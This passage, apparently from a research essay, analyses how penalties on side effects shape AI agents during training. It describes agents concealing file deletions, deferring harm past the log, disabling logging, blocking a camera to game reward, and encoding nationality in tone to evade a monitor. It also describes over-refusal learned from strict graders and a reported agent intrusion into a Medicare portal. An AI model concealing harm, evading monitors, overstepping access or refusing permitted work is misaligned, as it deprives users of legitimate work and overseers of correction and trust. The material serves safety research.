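On the server, suppose that a deletion of colleagues' files that appears in the log costs the full penalty of λ = 2. The agent can keep the deletion out of the log, but the extra work costs it 0.3 in task reward. When the log says nothing about other people's files, the critic assigns a probability p to a hidden deletion, and the agent loses 2p. Freeing all 50 gigabytes is worth 1.0, so the two ways of deleting the files earn:

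recorded: 1.0 − 2 = −1.0

concealed: 1.0 − 0.3 − 2p = 0.7 − 2p

The agent gets a higher reward by concealing a deletion than by letting it be recorded as long as p is below 0.85. The general threshold is 1 − c / λ, where c is the reward the agent gives up to conceal the deletion. Raising λ to 10 moves the threshold to 0.97, so with a heavier penalty on recorded harm, the critic must assign a higher probability of harm when nothing is recorded to deter concealment.

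Suspicion at that level also penalizes honest runs. The careful cleanup from earlier, worth 0.6, also leaves a log with no information about colleagues' files, so at p = 0.85 it receives a penalty of 1.7, nearly three times its worth. An agent that did nothing would receive the same penalty. The developer could instead penalize hidden harm more heavily than recorded harm, so that less suspicion is enough to deter concealment. But deterrence would still require an expected penalty of 1.7 on every log with no information about those files, including logs from honest runs.

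The table also includes an agent that does the careful cleanup and spends another 0.2 documenting it with a full list of everyone's files before and after.

| What the agent does | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes colleagues' files, recorded | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Deletes colleagues' files, concealed | 0.6 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Cleans up carefully, silent log | 0.5 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
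| Cleans up carefully, documented | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The concealed deletion earns 0.1 more than the quiet careful cleanup in every column, and would at any value of p, because the two leave the same record and receive the same penalty. Retraining the critic as concealment spreads would raise p for all silent logs, but this wouldn't help, because GRPO compares runs from the same group and the concealed deletion would still earn more than the honest quiet run.

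Documentation changes the outcome, because the documented cleanup scores higher than the concealed deletion once p is above 0.15. A moderately suspicious critic can therefore work if the agent can prove that it did no harm, although the developer loses 0.2 of task reward in every run. That is overjustification by Lang and colleagues' definition, but it may be worthwhile here. The proof also has to be something a harmful run can't produce, perhaps a complete file listing made by the operating system rather than a reassuring sentence in the closing report.

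### How harm ends up outside the record

Some harm goes unrecorded by chance. For example, an agent might clear its own cache, and an hour later a colleague's program might crash because it was using one of the deleted files. The log does not show the crash because nobody designed it to cover that program. If clearing the cache earns the same reward whether or not the program crashes, training does not directly encourage or discourage these crashes, but they will become more common if the agent clears the cache more often.

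Training can also shift an agent toward harm that the log doesn't record. Suppose the agent sometimes deletes colleagues' files directly and sometimes schedules the deletion for the night, after the log has closed. Both earn the same task reward if the success check counts space that the scheduled deletion will free. Only direct deletions incur the penalty, so the agent learns to schedule more of its deletions, even if it doesn't know why scheduling earns more reward.

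Tampering changes the record itself, for example by turning off logging before the deletion. An agent could also discover this by accident. If it switched off a slow logging program to save time and later deleted files, the run would score well, and training would reinforce both steps.

By checking the disk in a sample of runs from before and after training, a developer can tell whether the record misses some deletions by chance or training has moved harm outside the record. Suppose recorded deletions fall from 10 percent of runs to 1 percent. If unrecorded deletions stay at 2 percent, the penalty has reduced the harm that the record covers. If they rise from 2 to 11 percent, training has only moved the harm. The critic's scores would look the same in both cases. Penalties on measured change have a similar limitation, since they cover only changes that appear in the agent's observations.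 Tampering may leave signs, such as a log that stops halfway through a run. A program can check for these without determining whether the run did harm.

### Tampering that takes several steps

Turning off the logging leads to reward only through the deletion that follows, so an agent learns to do it only if training gives that step credit for the later reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training agents without giving earlier steps that credit.

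The test of this idea uses a small grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole. The camera monitors the hole, and the run ends when it detects a box going in. But the agent earns 1 point for every box, so it can score higher by first pushing a box in front of the camera and then getting both boxes into the hole. The agent loses 0.01 points per step and a run lasts at most 50 steps, so the total step penalty is at most 0.5 points. The agent therefore always gains by blocking the camera if it can still deliver both boxes.

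Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for the sum of all the rewards that follow. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, chooses it for a single step:

immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's prediction of how much the action will help with the task, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still work toward distant goals, but only through steps the overseer can see are useful in advance. Blocking the camera doesn't look useful for getting one box into the hole, so it gets no approval, and the extra point that comes later isn't credited to that action.

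The agent trained with MONA pushed one box into the hole and left the camera alone. When Farquhar and colleagues let the agent optimize over more steps, it learned to block the camera. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some settings gave good performance without tampering. The test was easier in that the approval came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way, whereas a critic on the server would have to work out which steps are harmless. The agent was also a table of values for each position on the grid, not a language model.

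Two further experiments gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. A judge checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, which raised its reward while its programs did worse on separate, better tests. With MONA, it earned less reward and wrote better programs. Similarly, an agent that writes the closing report on its own cleanup produces part of the evidence used to score it.

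In the other experiment, the model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the right answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70 percent of the time. Without using nationality, the best possible average score was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than that and rarely triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more favorably for applicants of one nationality and to base its decision on the tone. With MONA, it scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality no longer affected its decisions.

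The experiment shows that a model can pass information through a channel the monitor doesn't recognize, but the reward for good decisions was enough to cause this, even without a penalty for mentioning nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model gained reward for mentioning nationality, and it still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, and that this shaped what it tried.

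### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a strategy, even an excellent one, if the overseer doesn't foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players thought was a blunder until the game was over. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would rather increase monitoring. They reserve it mainly for much more capable agents, or for cases where a developer can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to find them all.

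MONA also does not prevent harm that takes a single step. If one command both deletes a colleague's folder and leaves no entry in the log, the agent needs no preparation, and only the critic's judgment of that command can discourage it. The steps therefore have to be small enough that no single one can do serious damage before somebody judges it. On the server, that could mean asking the critic about every command instead of once per run, which would require many more judgments. The agent would also have a reason to make each command look useful to the critic. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they expect misleading single steps to be easier to detect than a plan spread over many steps.

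### Showing the critic more

Lang and colleagues hope their results will encourage researchers to let evaluators observe the whole environment, which is the most direct remedy for an incomplete record. If the critic on the server received a comparison of the disk before and after each run, the concealed deletion would earn 0.7 − 2 = −1.3, and the quiet, careful cleanup would keep its full 0.6. The critic would no longer need to suspect harm when the record leaves something out, so it would neither overestimate nor underestimate this harm.

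Complete evidence takes more resources to collect, and Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few complete evaluations with many partial ones. Suppose the critic sees a disk comparison in a randomly chosen share a of runs and otherwise gives no penalty when the logs show no side effects. The concealed deletion then earns 0.7 − 2a on average, against 0.6 for the quiet cleanup. Comparing the disk in just over 5 percent of runs would be enough to make the quiet cleanup earn more, provided that the agent can't tell which runs those are.

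However, GRPO's division by the spread of rewards within a group would undo much of this benefit. In a group of eight with one concealed deletion and seven quiet cleanups, the deletion's reward is 0.1 higher than the others without a disk comparison and 1.9 lower with one. The division turns these differences into about +2.5 and −2.5, so disk comparisons would have to cover more than half of the runs to discourage concealment in such a group. A developer who relies on occasional complete evidence should leave out the division, so that one large penalty can outweigh many small gains.

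Some effects are discovered only long after a run ends. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent was working on an internal evaluation and that OpenAI noticed the activity while looking for misaligned behavior by its models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the breach happened on June 19, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on September 10, and the agency's staff found the message about 36 hours later.

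Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the government's investigation would examine why Australia's own systems had missed the breach, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. These accounts give no evidence that a side-effect penalty caused or hid the breach. The case is relevant here because eight weeks passed between the breach and its discovery. It also suggests that a fuller record is not always enough. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing old runs, so the evidence had presumably been in storage all along without anyone recognizing it.

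A critic that scores each run as soon as it ends can't account for such discoveries. Waiting for them is rarely practical, since 300 updates with an eight-week wait for each would take about 46 years. Liang and colleagues (2025), whose work Farquhar and colleagues discuss, propose showing evaluators a simulation of an action's consequences. In the server example, a developer could restore a copy of the disk, run everyone's usual programs on it for a simulated week and give the critic a list of what broke.

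Farquhar and colleagues object to feedback that depends on outcomes. In the loan experiment, they tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The trained model went back to encoding nationality in the summary's tone, because the tone swayed the fixed copy and led to better outcomes. Approval that depends on results gives the agent a reason to influence whatever produces them. The researchers consider an overseer's unaided prediction safer than any simulation, and a simulation safer than real outcomes, though they expect more dependence on outcomes to bring higher measured reward.

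How far this objection applies to side effects depends on what the agent can influence. In the loan task, the decision-maker read text that the agent had written. The agent can't influence a disk comparison made by a separate machine in this way, and can improve its result only by losing fewer files or by causing the loss somewhere the comparison doesn't check. A simulated week in which another language model plays the twenty users would be more like the loan task, because the agent could leave notes that persuade them not to complain.

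### Keeping some evidence out of training

A developer may also deliberately withhold evidence from the critic. Once a score depends on part of the record, training favors whatever makes that part look better, so that part may become less useful for finding out what the agent did.

OpenAI applies this reasoning to the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. According to OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, the company avoids penalizing misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that the reasoning stays informative to monitors, but it found that it had broken this rule to a limited extent. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explains that the mistake involved graders, language models that read transcripts and produce scores that feed into the reward,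 as the critic does here. OpenAI corrected the affected rewards and reported no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis.

This result gives limited support to either side. A small amount of accidental grading did no obvious damage, but a critic that penalized the agent's reasoning in every run would apply much more pressure. Keeping the reasoning away from the critic also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative, because a model can come to write less of it down for reasons unrelated to a penalty. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text.

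Withholding the reasoning also has a drawback, since the critic can miss harm that only the reasoning reveals. If the agent wrote that a folder probably belonged to a colleague and deleted it anyway, a critic that saw only the command might mistake the deletion for routine work. Training would then not penalize the harm, and the developer would find it only by reading the reasoning separately.

Evidence is most worth showing to the critic when the easiest way for the agent to make it look better is to do less harm. Files missing from an independently made disk image meet this condition fairly well. The agent's reasoning and closing report are better candidates for withholding from the critic, because the agent can reword them without deleting any fewer files. Logs fall in between, depending on whether the agent can write to them or disable them.

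If a developer keeps some evidence out of training but uses it to decide which agents to keep, the agents are still selected to some extent for looking harmless on that evidence. A developer who trains ten agents and keeps the one with the least suspicious reasoning has selected for harmless behavior and for reasoning that doesn't reveal harm. Choosing among ten agents is much weaker selection than thousands of training updates, but if the developer repeats the choice with every new version, the evidence gradually stops being an independent check.

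## Penalties on harmless actions

A developer who worries about missed harms can make the critic penalize any action it can't confidently classify as harmless. The critic will then penalize more harmless actions, and the agent will learn from those penalties too. For example, if the critic penalizes most deletions of a certain kind, an agent meant to free disk space may stop making them even when its task requires them, which would lower its penalty but leave the disk full.

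In the careful cleanup of the server, deleting files that their owners had marked as junk earned the agent 0.2 more than clearing its cache alone. Suppose the critic never objects to clearing the cache but wrongly flags a share f of the runs in which the agent also deletes junk, and each flag costs the full λ. Deleting the junk then raises the average reward only if

λ · f < 0.2

With λ at 2, the agent earns more by leaving the junk alone if the critic flags more than one in ten of the runs where it handles the junk. With λ at 10, the threshold drops to one in fifty.

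### Learning when to say "I don't know"

The best evidence on how false alarms spread comes from question answering. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used GRPO in 814 runs to train models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A grader gave 1 point for an answer it accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore earned more on average than "I don't know" only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. A rejected correct answer corresponds to a false alarm, and saying "I don't know" corresponds to leaving a file alone.

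The graders included an answer key, five AI judges of about the same size as the models, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose errors the researchers chose. At their ordinary settings, most of the smaller judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models hardly learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance raised the judges' thresholds. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only about 35 percent of the untrained model's answers. One judge gave "Rome" a 96 percent chance of being the right capital for the Roman Republic but rejected it because the threshold was about 98 percent.

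Before training, the Llama model could name the capitals of 187 former states on a test list, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. After training against this judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98 percent of them, though none of these questions had appeared in training. It still answered nearly all questions about the capitals of present-day countries.

### Errors about one answer and errors about a kind

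A judge's errors about single answers barely carried over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the model had memorized answers that this judge rewarded. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

A grader's correct knowledge hardly carried over to new questions either. Models trained with well-informed graders corrected only about one more answer per hundred questions than models that learned from their own most common answers. Yue and Vance explain that training can only choose among answers the model already gives, and that the grader isn't there for a new question. The model then has only its own confidence and whatever it has learned about kinds of question.

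When a grader rejected correct answers to one kind of question, Llama learned to refuse other questions of that kind. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly. The researchers copied a judge's rejections into a fixed grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, then changed only its verdicts on those twelve. With a grader that accepted all twelve answers, Llama refused an average of 5 percent of the test questions about former-state capitals it knew (0 to 13 percent across three runs), compared with 90 percent when the grader rejected all twelve (79 to 100 percent across three runs).

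With a stricter grader, even four rejections did most of the damage to Llama.

| Correct former-state answers rejected in training | Llama: known capitals refused | Qwen: known capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

Other graders rejected about as many training answers in total but rejected none about capitals. Models trained with these graders refused at most 2 percent of the questions about the capitals of former states. Refusal depended on whether the grader rejected answers of one recognizable kind while accepting similar answers of other kinds.

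The critic might correctly learn that a certain folder on the server contains junk, but this would be little use to the agent on another server. A doubt about deleting anything in other people's folders would be easy to apply on any server, because the agent can tell from a file's location that it belongs to someone else. This step from answers to actions is an inference.

The models also carried over the form of their answers. When a grader rewarded long answers, they gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. Describing a deletion favorably is also a matter of form, so an agent could learn to do this from a few harms the critic missed, then do it again when deleting other files.

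### A doubt that became a rule

The trained models were often more extreme than their judges. At the strictest setting, the OLMo judge rejected 84 percent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day countries. After training against this judge, Llama refused 89 percent of the questions about former states but only 5 percent of those about present-day countries. Even when the judge would have accepted its answer about a former state, Llama refused 62 to 95 percent of the time across the four main judges.

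The models could still name the capitals. When Yue and Vance prevented them from answering "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 95 percent of the former-state capitals it had refused to name, and Qwen for 90 percent. An agent that stops deleting junk files might also still be able to delete them. A test that specified which file to delete could then miss the problem, because the agent would fail only when it had to decide for itself what to delete.

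More general refusal can do more damage. On one set of questions, the answer key marked 37 to 39 percent of correct answers wrong because it allowed too few ways of writing them. These errors affected all kinds of question, and in four of six runs the Qwen model ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer, those four models were right about 4 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the untrained model. In the experiments on cheating, random errors did less damage than consistent ones, but false alarms can still teach an agent to do nothing if doing nothing is always safe.

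### Why strictness makes the error more likely

The obvious response to missed harms is to raise the threshold. The table shows the results when Yue and Vance did this with one judge and the Llama model. The overall score runs from 0 to 100, and an answer of "I don't know" counts as 50. The untrained model scored 80.7.

| Answers the judge accepts | Wrong answers it accepts | Correct answers it rejects | Wrong answers on new questions after training | Known former-state capitals refused | Overall score |
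|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 49% | 13% | 18% | 0% | 81.7 |
| 64% | 18% | 26% | 6% | 42% | 81.0 |
| 49% | 6% | 42% | 2% | 88% | 74.3 |
| 37% | 2% | 56% | Under 1% | 98% | 69.0 |

At the second setting, the model has already lost 42 percent of a category it had learned. The setting still looks like a good choice because it cuts wrong answers by two thirds and lowers the overall score by less than a point. The 42 percent is an average of five runs, which ranged from 10 to 68 percent, so a developer who trained only once could easily see a much smaller loss.

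Some false alarms are unavoidable at a high threshold. If a share ρ of all runs is harmless and the critic passes a share A of all runs, it must flag at least

1 − A / ρ

of the harmless ones. If 90 percent of the server agent's runs are harmless and the critic passes only 45 percent of all runs, it flags at least half of the harmless runs, however much it knows about files.

The critic flags the harmless runs it is uncertain about. When Yue and Vance replaced the strictest judges with random rejections that produced the same amount of abstention, Llama still refused 50 percent of the questions about capitals of former states, compared with 89 to 98 percent under the judges. Strictness alone accounts for a large part of Llama's loss at that setting. At the second setting in the table, random rejections caused a loss of only about 5 percent, so most of the loss came from the judge's uncertainty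 about former states.

A more knowledgeable judge helps as long as it isn't too strict. At their ordinary settings, neither Sonnet nor a judge that could read the correct answers caused any loss of former-state capitals. But when the researchers made the judge with the answers as strict as the other judges, Llama refused about 73 percent of the capitals.

A critic that judges agents' actions involves the same trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether the company's coding agent may run a command. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about what the first stage flagged. The first stage alone raised false alarms on 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of harmful ones. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4 percent but missed harms rose to 17 percent. The figures for missed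 harms come from only 52 examples, all real actions that went beyond what a user wanted.

This classifier blocks actions and does not train the agent, so a false alarm does little harm. The agent is told why its action was blocked and usually finds another way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the company has since made it the default on several plans. If a developer used the classifier's verdicts as a training penalty, a false alarm would affect every later run. At 8.5 percent per action, a harmless run of fifty actions would have about a 99 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. Training would then favor runs with fewer actions, whether or not the extra actions did harm.

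The information given to the critic also affects whether it penalizes harmless actions. When Anthropic showed the classifier only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest harms but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. A side-effect critic that reads only the command log would presumably penalize deleting junk even when the owner had permitted it, because the permission is not in the log.

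### Doubts that a jury shares

Using several critics did not protect Yue and Vance's models from one critic's peculiar doubts, because the judges mostly had the same doubts. When one judge rejected a correct answer at the strictest setting, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88 percent of cases. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers in training. After training with this jury, Qwen refused to name 85 percent of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused to name 95 percent.

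The jury was better than its individual members at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a looser threshold, it would have rejected only two to four of the twelve while accepting no more wrong answers than a single judge. The researchers didn't train a model using the jury at that threshold.

They did find a cheaper grader that needs no judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and used the most common answer as the key if at least 20 of them agreed. Models trained this way scored, on average, within 0.2 points of those trained with the real answer key, and refused only about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals. This remedy doesn't carry over easily to side effects. Agreement among a model's answers is some evidence that the answer is correct, but consistent behavior doesn't show that an action is harmless, because an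 agent could delete colleagues' files in every run.

### Doubts that distillation adds

The smaller penalty model can penalize actions that the critic would rate as harmless. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) criticizes an earlier cost model, which was trained to score text for harm, for giving high scores to harmless answers. In one example, a user writing a novel asked how a character could pick a lock. The answer advised calling a locksmith, but the earlier model scored it 0.80 for harm. A model that Pandit and colleagues trained on "harmful" and "harmless" labels scored it 0.05.

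They give two reasons for such errors. The earlier model reacted to words such as "dangerous" even in a warning. It was also trained partly on pairs of answers, in which one had to score as more harmful than the other even if both were harmless. Five answers have five labels but ten possible pairs, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A distilled penalty trained on yes-or-no judgments would avoid the second problem, but it could still learn to react to the word "delete".

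### From answers to actions

No experiment appears to have repeated Yue and Vance's test with an agent and a side-effect critic. They considered a step in that direction, using harmless and harmful requests that a model could answer or refuse. But they trained no models, because neither of the two judges they tried rejected any category of harmless request much more often than the others. Their finding depends on the judge having doubts about a particular kind of case, and a side-effect critic may not have such doubts.

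A penalty can make an agent too cautious. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, a 2025 paper on safe reinforcement learning, a simulated robot hand learned to handle a pen under a limit on safety violations. As the limit was tightened, the hand failed less often but became more cautious, and at the tightest setting it learned not to move. The agent was penalized only for actual violations, so false alarms did not cause the inactivity. The paper attributes it to heavy penalties early in training, which discouraged the agent from trying the actions it needed to learn the task.

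Language-model agents have also become overcautious after safety training. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested agents trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Two agents trained with one method refused to use their tools at the first step of 46 to 47 percent of harmless tasks, before reading any such material. Single-exchange tests had suggested a false-alarm rate below 5 percent. Another version of that method, applied to a different Llama model, produced almost no such failures. All of these agents learned from examples or preferences rather than from a penalty.

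Refusal can also spread from text to actions. *Before Retrieval Begins*, a 2026 study of tool use, trained six models to refuse harmful requests in writing, with no tool use in the training data. Three of them then made fewer harmful tool calls while keeping 95 to 99 percent of their harmless ones. Two others stopped using tools on harmless requests as well. The same training can therefore have very different effects on harmless actions, but the study can't explain the difference because it trained each model only once.

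Penalties with accurate labels have produced better results. *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, a 2026 study of agents working under permission rules, lowered the reward whenever a program detected a violation. On tasks with restricted permissions, agents trained this way finished the job safely in 91.7 percent of attempts, compared with 72.9 percent before training and 25.0 percent after training on the task reward alone. They also did more authorized work when their permissions were wider. A learned penalty can preserve legitimate work too. In Jiang and colleagues' coding experiments, honest solutions that also passed hidden tests made up 16 to 17 percent of attempts with a penalty and 3 to 6 percent without one.

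### Testing by kind of action

Overall figures would not have revealed the lost capitals. At the strictest setting, models trained against judges refused 25.5 known answers per hundred new questions, compared with 26.6 for models that were trained with random rejections and abstained at the same rate. The judges changed which answers the models refused, but the total stayed about the same. In the experiment on the twelve verdicts, the models that lost 90 percent of the category abstained slightly less overall than those that kept it.

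Yue and Vance recommend running the judge on the untrained model's confident answers before training and counting its rejections by kind of answer. On the server, the developer would collect harmless runs, sort them by what the agent did, and see which kinds the critic flags most. A random sample could easily be too small, since the twelve decisive answers made up 1.6 percent of the training questions and a sample of a hundred would probably include only one or two.

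The categories also have to be narrow enough. In training, the judges rejected only 18 percent of Llama's confident correct answers about capitals, the lowest share of any of the ten kinds compared. Yet the trained models refused to give 87 percent of such answers on new questions. Most of the training questions were about familiar countries, while many of the new ones were about obscure places or former states. Similarly, a low rate of false alarms for deletions in general could hide a high rate for deleting files in other people's folders. At the milder setting where Llama had already lost 42 percent of the answers about capitals of former states, the counts hardly predicted which kinds of question it would refuse.

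Matched pairs of tasks can separate excessive caution from lack of skill. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) includes several versions of the same workflow, including one that looks risky but is authorized and one that looks routine but is unauthorized. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5 percent of the unauthorized actions but completed only 28.7 percent of the authorized tasks. A Qwen model completed 37.1 percent of the authorized tasks, while an "uncensored" version of it completed 90.2 percent, so the original's low score probably reflects caution more than inability. But the uncensored version blocked only 66.4 percent of the unauthorized actions, compared with 97.4 percent for the original. The study doesn't establish what kind of training made the models cautious.

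For the server, a matched pair could use the same folder and task, with a note from the owner marking the folder as junk in only one version. The developer should test the critic on both versions before training and the agent on both afterward. The problem may not appear in later logs, because an agent that has stopped deleting junk no longer triggers the false alarms that would show the critic was wrong.

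Adding more examples of refusal won't help an agent that has become too cautious. *Beyond Task Completion*, a 2026 study of agents that operate computers, found that examples of refusal produced most of the gain in safety, but examples in which the agent noticed a risk and finished the task safely did more to keep the agent useful. Adding more refusals could not replace those examples.

A developer can also penalize needless caution. *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, a 2026 paper on training agents to use tools safely, used a judge that penalized refusals of harmless tasks and favored completing the task in borderline cases. A side-effect critic with the same instruction would wrongly flag fewer deletions of junk, but it would also allow more borderline deletions that destroy the only copy of someone's data.
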